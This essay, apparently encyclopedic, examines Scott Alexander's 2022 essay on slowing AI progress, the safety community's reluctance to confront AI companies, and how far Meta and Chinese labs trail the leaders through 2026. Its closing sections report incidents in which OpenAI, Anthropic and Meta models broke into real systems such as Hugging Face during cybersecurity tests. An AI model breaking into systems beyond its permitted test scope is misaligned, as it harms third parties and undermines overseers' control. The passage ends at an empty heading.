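# Scott Alexander's "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" and the AI safety community's reluctance to call for a slowdown

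## What did the essay say, and was it against slowing AI?

*Why Not Slow AI Progress?* is an essay by Scott Alexander about why most people who feared that artificial intelligence could end the world were not campaigning to slow it down. Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, published it in August 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He labelled it "Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22", and an audio version came out the next day (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). The blog is one of the main gathering places of the rationalists, a movement of people who try to form truer beliefs and make better decisions. The movement overlaps heavily with effective altruism, whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people in both belong to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who worry that AI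 could cause human extinction.

Most of Alexander's readers already knew the terms used in this debate. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Safety research aims to keep those systems from causing serious harm, and its main part is alignment, which means making a system pursue what its makers intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A slowdown can be any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI progress, from fewer people joining the field to binding regulation.

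### Oil companies and environmentalists at the same party

Alexander opens by jokingly imagining that oil companies and environmental activists all considered themselves part of one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would work on fossil fuel safety, and everyone would go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this in 2022, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest capabilities companies.

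He supposes that people at those companies saw no contradiction, since airplanes need people to build them and people to keep them from crashing. But many people in AI safety believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best chance was to delay superintelligence until somebody did. To someone who believes this, helping to advance AI looks self-defeating.

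Alexander considers whether safety people should treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He rules out anything violent or illegal and has in mind milder steps, such as glaring a little at a friend who takes a job in capabilities research, or agitating for government regulation. People might support regulation because they trust officials to do it wisely, or because they expect the rules to be burdensome enough to hamstring the industry. He cites the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as rules that effectively stopped an industry.

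Alexander said the question readers most often asked him about AI safety was why the movement wasn't doing more to slow AI. He called it a great question and linked to two earlier posts in which members of the community had asked it themselves. He then observed that most people still weren't trying to slow AI, and asked why not. This framed the essay as a question about other people's behaviour, and he had not yet said whether he thought they were right.

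Alexander first points out that people worried about AI safety had founded the best capabilities companies, and had done so for safety reasons. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had said that as superintelligence came close, it might be best to pause, analyse the systems in minute detail and bring in the world's best mathematicians to establish their limits. Alexander guesses that the founders hoped to gather the AI talent in one place under careful leaders, who could take their time double-checking things because nobody was racing them. He wasn't sure how much of that ideal survived by 2022, when Google, which owned DeepMind, was taking away the company's autonomy.

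OpenAI is harder to explain. Its founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, also talked about danger from the beginning, but they could hardly say they were preventing a race when founding a second company had probably started one. Alexander admitted that he still didn't fully understand their thinking. Altman had given a justification involving asteroids, which Alexander checked against estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact at 0.0001% per century and the risk of extinction from building AI too fast at 10%, which is 100,000 times higher. Alexander allowed that the argument is stronger if the asteroids stand for superplagues or nuclear war. He also thought Altman might have preferred a nonprofit, as OpenAI then was, out of worry that the rich would use AI to replace all labour and keep the gains.

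Anthropic came last, when some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start what they described as an even more safety-conscious company. It raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists convinced by that pitch. Well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic, like the companies before it, had already turned to building the "Torment Nexus" (a running joke about companies that build the very thing science fiction writers warned against). Alexander thought that if it hadn't, it probably would eventually.

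Alexander complains that AI safety people not only declined to fight AI companies but kept creating them and leading investment in them. He headed this passage "No, We Will Not Stop Hitting Ourselves", which is evidence against reading the essay as a defence of the arrangement.

### The choice between 2040, 2044 and 2048

The race argument also relies on this history, because it assumes that the companies leading in 2022 were unusually open to worries about safety. Alexander wrote that people who work on AI policy mostly fear a race dynamic, a competition to build powerful AI first that leaves each competitor less time for safety. Racing companies would still take the basic precautions needed to make their products work, but they would have little time for longer-term or more theoretical dangers. A single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and hold back anything it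 wasn't confident about, so it would be good for the leading teams to stay ahead.

If the AI safety community ran a campaign to shame AI companies, modeled on climate activism, it would most affect the people capable of feeling ashamed. In 2022 those people worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had safety as part of their culture and took the community's arguments seriously. Their leaders might be persuaded, or their employees might complain and quit, and the companies would slow down. The lead would then pass to the companies just behind them, such as Alexander's examples of Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety.

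Alexander framed the result as a choice between OpenAI getting superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook getting it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably be willing to try whatever half-baked alignment measures researchers had by then, even if they took extra time and money. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, had said that AI would be fine and that warning people about existential risk was "irresponsible".

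The campaign in this example allows four more years of alignment research but leaves a less careful developer to build the AI. Whether that is better or worse depends on how much researchers could learn in four years and how much of it Facebook would bother to use. Alexander acknowledged this in a parenthesis straight after the comparison, where he called 2040 and 2044 "made-up numbers" and offered 2030 and 2060 as another possibility. Thirty extra years might bring a revolution in alignment so comprehensive that even sceptics would take notice, and then the careless company arriving late could be the better outcome. The earlier starting date also favours delay, since OpenAI would have had much less alignment research to draw on by 2030 than by 2040. Alexander didn't say which pair of dates was closer to the truth, and he didn't estimate how far behind Facebook was or how much a shaming campaign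 would slow anybody down. His argument therefore leaves open the length of the delay, which decides whether the campaign would help.

The argument also applies only to pressure that slows some companies more than others. A law that slowed OpenAI and Facebook equally would give Facebook no advantage, which is presumably why Alexander turned next to regulation.

Alexander considered several routes to a slowdown. AI would probably make the world feel "really crazy" some time before it became an existential danger, and by then there might be political support for action. Safety people could form a coalition with campaigners for algorithmic fairness, conservatives hostile to technology, organised labour and civil libertarians worried about surveillance. Or they could win the companies' support. Big drug companies are comfortable with the US Food and Drug Administration because they can afford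 lawyers and lobbyists that smaller competitors can't. A rule that only three big technology companies may research human-level AI, and must do so very slowly, might please those companies as much as the safety community.

Alternatively, the rules could limit training data, the text and other material AI systems learn from, rather than research itself. Privacy advocates were already asking who owns that material, so restricting it could slow research without directly attacking any company. The last route was technical standards, like those that government-backed bodies helped set for cryptography and wifi. Such standards sometimes spread from one country to the rest of the world. They are an odd fit with the other routes, because Alexander liked them for the chance that they might speed up the deployment of AI that really was safe.

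Alexander's complaints were political, and he raised no practical objection specific to any of these. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea of handing the field to three large companies, but he added that if that was what it took, "I will swallow my pride and go along." This suggests he did not oppose slowing AI.

The general objection was that American regulation does not reach China. Alexander wrote that China's government treated leadership in AI as a cornerstone of national security, partly for surveillance and partly for the pride of beating America at something so advanced. He therefore extended the choice between OpenAI in 2040 and Facebook in 2044 to include China in 2048. He thought an agreement with China, like past agreements on arms or the climate, would be very hard to get. When he said so to people in AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment,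 and he conceded the point and moved on.

### What safety people stood to lose

In a section headed "Cooperate / Defect?", Alexander treated the same question as one of loyalty. The terms come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which each of two players can do better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He wrote that the capabilities companies and the alignment community had a sort of alliance, which the community could keep or break by turning on its partners when they least expected it. If it turned on them, the community could lose three things.

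- **Safety teams and access to models.** Many of the companies employed safety researchers, funded them well and let them work on the latest systems. Alexander insisted that these teams did good work and weren't window-dressing. The companies did all this because they liked AI safety, and they might stop if AI safety declared war on them.
- **Goodwill among AI researchers.** Safety research needs recruits, and most of the possible recruits were students, academics or contributors to open-source projects. They felt neutral or positive about safety, and they generally liked AI research. If safety people tried as hard as they could to prevent that research, these recruits might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life.
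- **Help with interim measures.** Alexander knew of one team that was trying to get the companies to agree on a common policy about publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were hearing it out. They could also help to draft regulation. Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down when it got close to superintelligence, and other friendly companies might join him.

Alexander spent two sentences on the case for betrayal, which he called "pretty slim, actually", because the community would damage the companies closest to it, have a harder time damaging those further away, and lose every advantage on the list.

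These are all drawbacks of hostility. This part of the essay leaves out the reason people had proposed it, which was that it might delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to align it. Alexander also doesn't compare how much the safety teams were achieving with how much their employers were speeding up AI progress. A reader could accept every item on his list and still think a few years' delay would outweigh them.

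Alexander ended with AI policy, a growing field whose job was to have an answer, citing the Oxford-based Centre for the Governance of AI as an example. He thought some people in the field were brilliant, but whenever he asked them what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that maybe it was a secret. He granted that they had a hard job and good reasons to be discreet, but he didn't get the sense that the field had made many breakthroughs. He pointed interested readers to a career guide and asked them to let him know if they ever figured out the plan. He then returned to his earlier joke, now at his own side's expense, writing that until then everyone was a happy member of the Broader Fossil Fuel Community.

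### Two corrections

Alexander first corrected the impression that his post argued against slowing AI less than six weeks after publishing it. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, had discussed the post with Michaël Trazzi in an interview for The Inside View, part of which was titled "Contra Scott Alexander On Slowing Down AI Progress". On 18 September 2022, in *Open Thread 242*, one of his blog's regular posts for notices and reader comments, Alexander recommended the interview but doubted that Grace really disagreed with him. He said he had meant the post as "an overview of different opinions rather than a strong defense of one side".

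In December, Grace (2022) still introduced the essay in *Let's think about slowing down AI* as "raising reasons to dislike the idea". Other readers went further. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, on 20 March 2023, Alexander asked people to stop using the post as an argument against slowing AI. He complained that several had done so and that some had even tried to cite him as an "authority" on the point.

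Alexander also explained that he wrote the essay because every few weeks somebody would publish a piece saying the community should try to slow AI progress, without giving specifics. Everyone would agree, and nothing would happen. He wanted to move the discussion past that stage, but people kept publishing the same essays, now adding that nobody was slowing AI because he was against it. He rejected that claim, writing, "I'm not against it."

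The readers who misunderstood Alexander had some excuse, because his Astral Codex Ten essay has few of the usual signs of an overview of opinions. He attributes the fear of races to AI policy people, but he hardly ever says who holds the other views, and he argues much of the case as "we". He states flatly that "The biggest problem is China." He notes in brackets that his dates are invented, but when he repeats the choice with China added, he omits both that remark and the alternative of 2030 against 2060. A hurried reader therefore comes away with three dates and a strong hint about which to prefer. He also argues partly through loaded words like "betraying" and "declares war", and he gives the verdict "pretty slim, actually" in his own voice, without suggesting that it is anyone else's.

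"Why Not Slow AI Progress?" takes a side on whether to turn against the AI companies, so that part of the essay is not really an overview. But a slowdown need not involve turning against them. Alexander's rule for three big companies would have slowed AI with their enthusiastic help. He named several ways to slow AI, said he would set aside his objections to the one he found most distasteful, and complained that nobody could show him a plan.

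## Was there a taboo on calling for a slowdown, and what did it cost?

Four months before Alexander's essay, a pseudonymous writer called lc put much the same question to the AI safety community, more angrily. *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* (2022), posted on the rationalist discussion forum LessWrong, compared advanced AI to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences in case Iran gets a bomb, but it also tries to delay the bomb with sanctions, sabotage and attempts to get nuclear scientists to defect. lc argued that an Israeli strategist would keep trying to delay the bomb even if Iran were sure to get one eventually, because every day without it is a gain. Many LessWrong readers thought advanced AI would be worse than an Iranian bomb, and some had little hope that anyone would align it. lc expected such people to be trying to talk DeepMind's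 researchers out of their work, through outreach and nonviolent resistance, and was surprised to hear that the idea was "quasi-taboo".

### Whether "taboo" is the right word

lc had first written "taboo", and readers argued about the word. One replied that people had been discussing the idea on and off for five years, and that disagreeing with an idea isn't the same as forbidding it. Another felt no inhibition at all, but was puzzled that the subject got so little discussion. A third did feel inhibited, and likened it to the moment very early in the Covid pandemic when a shop clerk asked about a large purchase of canned goods. lc gave way, saying that the subject wasn't actually taboo and that the trouble had been "a lot of weird resistance".

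The reader who denied the taboo had argued for years against confronting the AI companies, but had since changed sides. The earlier argument relied on a comparison with climate policy. Governments struggle to limit emissions even though climatologists agree almost unanimously about the harm, and AI had no equivalent of climatology. The acknowledged experts on AI's dangers worked in the industry, as if only petroleum engineers could testify about fossil fuels. People working on AI safety therefore had to win the industry over, without antagonising it or calling for bans, "at least not yet".

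This reader changed their mind for two reasons. Their median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) had moved from about 2040 to about 2030. They had also stopped relying on the assumption that alarming demonstrations would alert people to the danger and make bans easier as AGI came closer.

The post has 678 points on LessWrong, nearly twice as many as a famous post from three days earlier in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), almost gave up hope of humanity surviving. One commenter took the agreement as a hint that the consensus against confrontation had never been quite real, and that people had been signalling it to one another. The score could fit a taboo, since LessWrong doesn't show who voted and people may privately approve of things they won't say aloud. But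 readers also upvote posts because they're interesting, so the score is weak evidence either way.

Grace adopted lc's term "quasi-taboo" that December and described it more exactly. People in her part of the community readily agreed that they shouldn't speed AI up, and they thought about coordinating a slowdown at some later stage, usually under another name. But they rarely considered working to slow AI down now. When the idea came up, the usual answer was "of course not", and they dropped the subject. She added that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and that things might be different in Washington or elsewhere in Berkeley.

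The most striking testimony comes from Richard Ngo, a former employee of two of the companies. In *What just happened?* (2026), he recalled rereading a post by the researcher Adam Shimi, one of the few early discussions of the community's failure to challenge AI companies, and finding that he had strong-downvoted it (LessWrong gives a strong vote extra weight). He thought he had done so because he was scared of the community alienating OpenAI, and he was "viscerally horrified" to be reminded of it. He also pointed to the comments under an earlier post by Ben Hoffman as a sign of how strong the resistance was. People rarely volunteer memories that make them look this bad, but while the downvote is on record, the motive is Ngo's own reconstruction, from a time when he had become a harsh critic of his former employers.

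There is good evidence that people could raise the subject. Essays calling for a slowdown kept appearing, as Alexander complained. In the same month as lc's post, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* argued that if MIRI thought alignment was failing, it should have told everyone else to try another approach.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, went further. According to an essay that Rob Bensinger wrote from Soares's notes, he wanted DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others to "hit the pause button on capabilities work", or at least to stop publishing it. But that essay dates from late 2022, after Alexander's, so it can't show what people felt free to say before August. It also begins with both men saying they were pleased that the conversation about AGI had lately become "more honest", which implies that it used to be less so. Soares thought a worldwide break from such work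 would be ideal but "isn't available to us". He urged individual researchers and companies to hold back anyway, but he wasn't proposing a campaign.

People discussed and upvoted the idea of a slowdown and published essays about it, so "taboo" is too strong a word for the idea itself. The word better fits acting on the idea in ways that would make enemies, such as shaming a company, asking its researchers to quit or accusing its leaders of bad faith. In *AGI in sight*, employees of a company that others could see as a competitor wrote that the AI race was worse than they felt able to describe. They expected to be punished heavily under "niceness norms" if they said more, but they also cited legal constraints, which are separate from any taboo.

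### Strategy, careers or utopia

Some of the reluctance was reasoned strategy. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who thought that regulation to slow AGI research would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected the attempt to do harm by making AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Alexander similarly worried about losing the goodwill of possible recruits. Byrnes was making predictions about politics and about how researchers would react, which could be checked against events.

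Grace objected that people often call pressure for caution "defection". She wrote that this turns a practical fear of retaliation into a moral rule, and that the accurate description would be "we might get punished". She didn't see why cooperation should require safety people to keep quiet about what they wanted while the companies built dangerous AI. If she's right, the word "defection" could have made a debatable strategy of staying quiet feel like a taboo on speaking up.

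Social and career ties are a less flattering explanation. Grace noticed that people dislike projects that put them in conflict with others. Ngo more strongly described an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people", combined with a habit of interpreting everybody's motives charitably. He admitted that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he had joined OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, also had ties to OpenAI, having given it $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board.

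A third possibility is that safety people wanted what the companies were building. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argued that safety people and the companies both believed humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI was the best tool for reaching it, and that they differed mainly over how hard alignment would be. Most environmentalists don't share the equivalent belief about fossil fuels. Some want less economic activity, and others want abundant energy from other sources. Only a minority accept that fossil fuels will remain important and try to make them cleaner, and these people might well go to oil companies' parties. The reply places AI safety researchers with that minority.

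Several motives on Grace's list fit this explanation. People who expect AI to bring very long lives may see a delay as fatal to them, even if it does later generations little harm. People grateful for technology find it painful to side with Luddites, and working out how to build a mind is an absorbing project that feels right to join. But the shared hope can't fully explain the reluctance, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom shared it and still tentatively concluded in his book *Superintelligence* that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad for humanity as a whole, since it would leave less time to work out how to control AI.

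These explanations would lead people to behave differently. If strategy was the main reason, people should have changed position when their forecasts changed, as lc's reader did. They should also have been glad for others to do the campaigning that would have ended their own friendships. Grace saw little sign of that, and she called it "a huge oversight" to drop the idea because the AI safety community was badly placed to pursue it. If careers and friendships were the main reason, people should have become more outspoken after leaving the companies, and those who never depended on the companies should have been outspoken all along. Ngo fits this pattern, but people who leave a company have often changed their minds already. To test the utopian explanation, a survey could have asked safety researchers whether they would support a slowdown that every company accepted and that seemed likely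 to work. Worries about politics or friends would not explain a refusal.

Asking people for their reasons would be of limited help. In the comments on Ngo's post, a member of ACS, a small research group, recalled that in early 2023 the group had seen several obvious ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their working. It published none of them. It got almost no credit for this, and it had trouble keeping staff and finding money. The commenter thought that such incentives seldom make people knowingly do harm for pay, and more often shift their beliefs until the rewarded choice looks harmless or even helpful. A researcher could therefore make Byrnes's argument sincerely and still believe it partly because of where they worked.

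Byrnes and lc's reader both gave arguments against seeking regulation or bans that make sense on their own terms, so strategy probably explains much of the reluctance to seek them. It explains less well why people wouldn't criticise a company's claims on a forum read mostly by other rationalists. Ngo's downvote could reflect either strategy or a taboo, since a fear of alienating OpenAI comes from the same concern as Alexander's argument about good relations.

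### Plans nobody drew up and claims nobody challenged

One alleged effect of the taboo is that ideas for slowing AI stayed vague. Grace listed measures that few people had worked through, including limits on the supply of computing power and agreed precautions for laboratories to take in defined situations. She also suggested a journal that would verify results and record who had them first without releasing the details, modelled on an arrangement that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues used to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. She thought the community applied a double standard by taking on enormous technical problems with enthusiasm but treating political ones as reasons to stop. It's hard to know how much the taboo was to blame, because proposals can also stay vague when they are difficult and nobody is paying for the work.

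Ngo's example of an unchallenged claim is an argument he heard from Sam Altman in 2022 or 2023. Altman said that rushing towards AGI would be good for safety because it would reduce a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could make AI progress dangerously sudden once someone exploited it. Ngo says he flinched from doubting Altman's sincerity. Later he heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power that Altman had presented as a danger. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman might instead have changed his mind, but either way the contradiction called for a public answer. Ngo thinks OpenAI's own safety people and the wider community were far too accepting.

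### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Ngo's biggest charge is that "alignment" became a justification for capabilities research, and his main example is the work that led to ChatGPT. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems too capable for them to check unaided. But the engineering they did was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers started with simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied RLHF to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done very little of this work differently.

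Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, pushed the company to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because he thought stronger models would help alignment research. For example, feedback on a model's conversation is only useful if the model can hold a conversation. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the scale-up internally and Irving supported it.

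By 2021 John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, was working on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. As Ngo remembers it, Schulman presented this as alignment work on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers motivated by alignment joined him. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 brought many billions of dollars into the field.

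Christiano has defended his part in this. As Ngo quotes him, he thinks ChatGPT's effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues, in which a model imitates example conversations without human scoring. He also makes an overhang argument that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

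Ngo finds both arguments suspect and refers readers to a fuller reply by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He answers the first with OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that, by his reading of the paper, had been trained on examples. RLHF therefore seemed to help more than a hundredfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He adds that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF, produced "fairly unhinged outputs". Demis Hassabis drew a similar lesson from DeepMind's chatbot, saying "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

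Ngo disputes the overhang argument. He says progress usually compounds, so earlier work lets people do more later. Safety people had found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit the pace. He calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps", where the assumed limit is always whatever no safety person has yet decided to work on.

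Ngo has the stronger case on whether RLHF made chatbots better, although the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to him that InstructGPT had trained on its raters' preferences and probably overfitted to them. Christiano's claim was about ChatGPT's effect on the world, which is harder to settle because we can't know whether a slightly worse chatbot would still have caused a sensation, or whether another company would have released a good one within the year. Much of the evidence about what people intended also comes from Ngo's memory and private conversations. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that doesn't hold them to account.

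Criticism might not have changed much. lc described trying it on EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that released language models of the kind OpenAI kept to itself. lc joined the group's online chat and argued politely with several members for about an hour, and some of them conceded that publishing one of their technical posts had been a mistake. Soon afterwards the group began trying to use its models for alignment research, as it had already suggested it would. lc thought the conversation had helped but had "no idea" whether it did in the long term. EleutherAI's members already believed that AI was dangerous, though, and one commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI didn't share their views and would take the same approach badly.

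## Would slowing the careful companies have handed the lead to careless ones?

Shaming OpenAI into slowing down would be a mistake if it only meant that Facebook built superintelligence instead. That was Alexander's worry in 2022, and it depends on four assumptions:

- The leading companies are more careful than their followers, and their care makes the AI they build safer.
- The followers are close enough behind to overtake.
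- The pressure to slow down falls mainly on the leaders.
- The delay doesn't produce enough safety research to make up for having a less careful developer.

The delay would be worth having if it produced enough research, even if all the other assumptions on the list were true. If any of those assumptions is false, a campaign would do less harm than Alexander feared.

### When is it worth building?

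Grace thought people were too quick to treat AI as an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, a country that arms alone can take everything its rival has, so each side arms regardless of what the other does. Grace's version adds a chance that building AI destroys everyone. Two sides each have 10 units of value and choose whether to build powerful AI, which uses up 1 unit. If either side builds, both lose their 10 units with probability p. If they survive, a side that built alone takes the other's 10, and if both built, each keeps what it had.

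Suppose p is 0.5. A side that builds alone loses 1 by building and is then equally likely to gain or lose 10, so its expected payoff is −1. The other side loses 10 either way, in the disaster or to the builder. If both sides build, each loses 1 by building and has an even chance of losing another 10, so each has an expected payoff of −6.

| Expected payoffs (A, B) at p = 0.5 | B builds | B doesn't build |
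|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **A doesn't build** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other. If its rival builds, it gets −6 by building too and −10 by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 0 by doing the same and −1 by building.

Grace didn't calculate the values of p at which the best choice changes, but they follow from her rules. If the rival builds, building brings −1 − 10p and holding back brings −10, so building is better when p is below 0.9. If the rival holds back, building brings 9 − 20p and holding back brings 0, so building is better only when p is below 0.45. Each side should therefore build whatever the other does when p is below 0.45, as in an ordinary arms race. Each should match the other when p is between 0.45 and 0.9, and neither should build when p is above 0.9.

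Grace made up the numbers behind these thresholds, so they aren't estimates of real danger. She also pointed out that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the expense of building AI. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 and conquest stays at 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because holding back doesn't protect either side from a disaster its rival causes. So even a fairly small risk can make it sensible to hold back, provided the other side does too.

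The game leaves out most of what worried Alexander. It sets the same risk whoever builds the AI, so neither side is more careful than the other. Neither starts ahead, and neither can go slowly or spend the time on safety.

### Safety work against a racing rival

Grace also made a spreadsheet that models some of this, in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. A player who puts more into capabilities than the other is more likely to build AGI first, and each player benefits from a fraction of the other's safety work.

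In Grace's main example, the rival puts everything into capabilities. Unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival would also use its power less wisely, so even aligned AGI in its hands has a 5% chance of turning out somewhat badly. Switching from no safety work to only safety work cuts the other player's chance of being first from 50% to zero, but half of that work carries over to the rival. In Grace's model, this player should put everything into safety, though she thought most people would say it should race.

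If the player races, the winner will have done no safety work, and the chance of doom is 7% whoever wins. If the player works only on safety, the rival is certain to win but gets halfway to full safety. If that means an even chance that the rival's AGI is aligned, the risk of doom falls to 3.5%. The main drawback is a 2.5% chance that the rival aligns its AGI but uses it poorly.

The result depends on how much of the safety work carries over to the rival. If the rival ignored it, the work would achieve nothing, because the player who did it would never build AGI. Alexander feared something close to this with Facebook. Grace said her models "probably aren't very good" and that the best choice in them changes with the numbers used, but they show that a careless rival isn't enough to make racing the right choice.

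### How far behind are Meta and China?

Alexander's hypothetical dates put Facebook four years behind OpenAI and China eight years behind. Yudkowsky had guessed at a much smaller gap, writing in a passage Grace quotes that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world "a year(?) later".

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that American developers built every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

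In April 2026 the US government's testing centre judged that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which finished above Anthropic's recent flagship in a ranking of users' preferences. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. The UK AI Security Institute, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted that month, put the best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

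In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, rebuilt its index so that most of it relied on private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't train on. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. The earlier gap may have been smaller partly because some models had been trained on the tests, although the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks.

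Meta, Facebook's parent company, has also come within months of the leaders. In April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored about what leading models had scored two months earlier, according to Epoch AI. Its later Muse Wonder ranked fourth in mid-November on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Artificial Analysis rated Muse Wonder less favorably, giving it 44 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

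| Index | Leader | Meta | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159 | Muse Spark, 155 | Kimi K2.6, 152 |
| Artificial Analysis, October–November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Muse Wonder, 44 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |
| Arena, November 2026, from IT之家 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 | Muse Wonder, 1511 | Kimi K3, 1488 |

The Arena scores look closest, but they measure what users like, and ordinary questions may not show which model is more capable. By the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users prefer Google's model to Moonshot's about 56% of the time.

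Percentages can mislead in the same way. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) put the gap at 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%. But Epoch AI calculated that the leading score on its index rises by only 14 points a year, so a 3% gap on that scale would be roughly four months of progress. This conversion is rough, since Epoch puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones in early 2026, yet the 8-point gap between them would be about seven months of progress at the index's usual rate.

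Gaps this small support Alexander's argument in one way. If the leaders had stopped at almost any time since 2023, others would have matched their best models in about a year or less. Slowing only the leaders would therefore leave much less time for safety research than the four years he imagined.

A short lead weakens the case for keeping careful companies in front. The lead was meant to give them time for safety, but a company that is seven months ahead can hold back for seven months at most before losing it. That doesn't add much safety either, so keeping careful companies ahead and slowing only them both look worse than slowing everyone.

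The followers might also move more slowly if they had nobody to follow. A seven-month gap is the time they take to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and the leaders' models can help them get there. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It said they had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). If the leaders stopped, the followers would catch up and then have to make the next advances themselves.

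Some kinds of pressure can slow the followers too. Shame probably falls only on the leaders, especially as there are so many followers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American champions against "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. But limits on chips can slow all the Chinese developers at once. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

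### Did the leaders stay careful?

The companies that Alexander thought most open to safety still lead. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models on the October index, and Google DeepMind came next. It's less clear that these companies are still more careful than the rest.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, attributes growing calls for a pause to "highly publicised alignment failures from OpenAI and Anthropic". In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of its models breaking into real systems during tests and judges that the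 models acted recklessly. But CNN reported a similar problem at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

These incidents are bad evidence that careful companies can be trusted to keep control of what they build. We can't learn much from them about which companies are more careful, because a company that looks harder for failures, or is more honest about them, will report more.

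Open weights are a better reason to worry about the followers. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 so that companies and governments could customise it and run it on their own machines. If it turned out to be dangerous, Moonshot couldn't withdraw every copy, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic can switch off a model that runs only on servers they control.

Grace argued that it's futile for safety-minded people to win the race if they don't know how to make their AI safe enough for people to survive. Alexander made a similar point a year after his original essay.

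### Alexander returns to races

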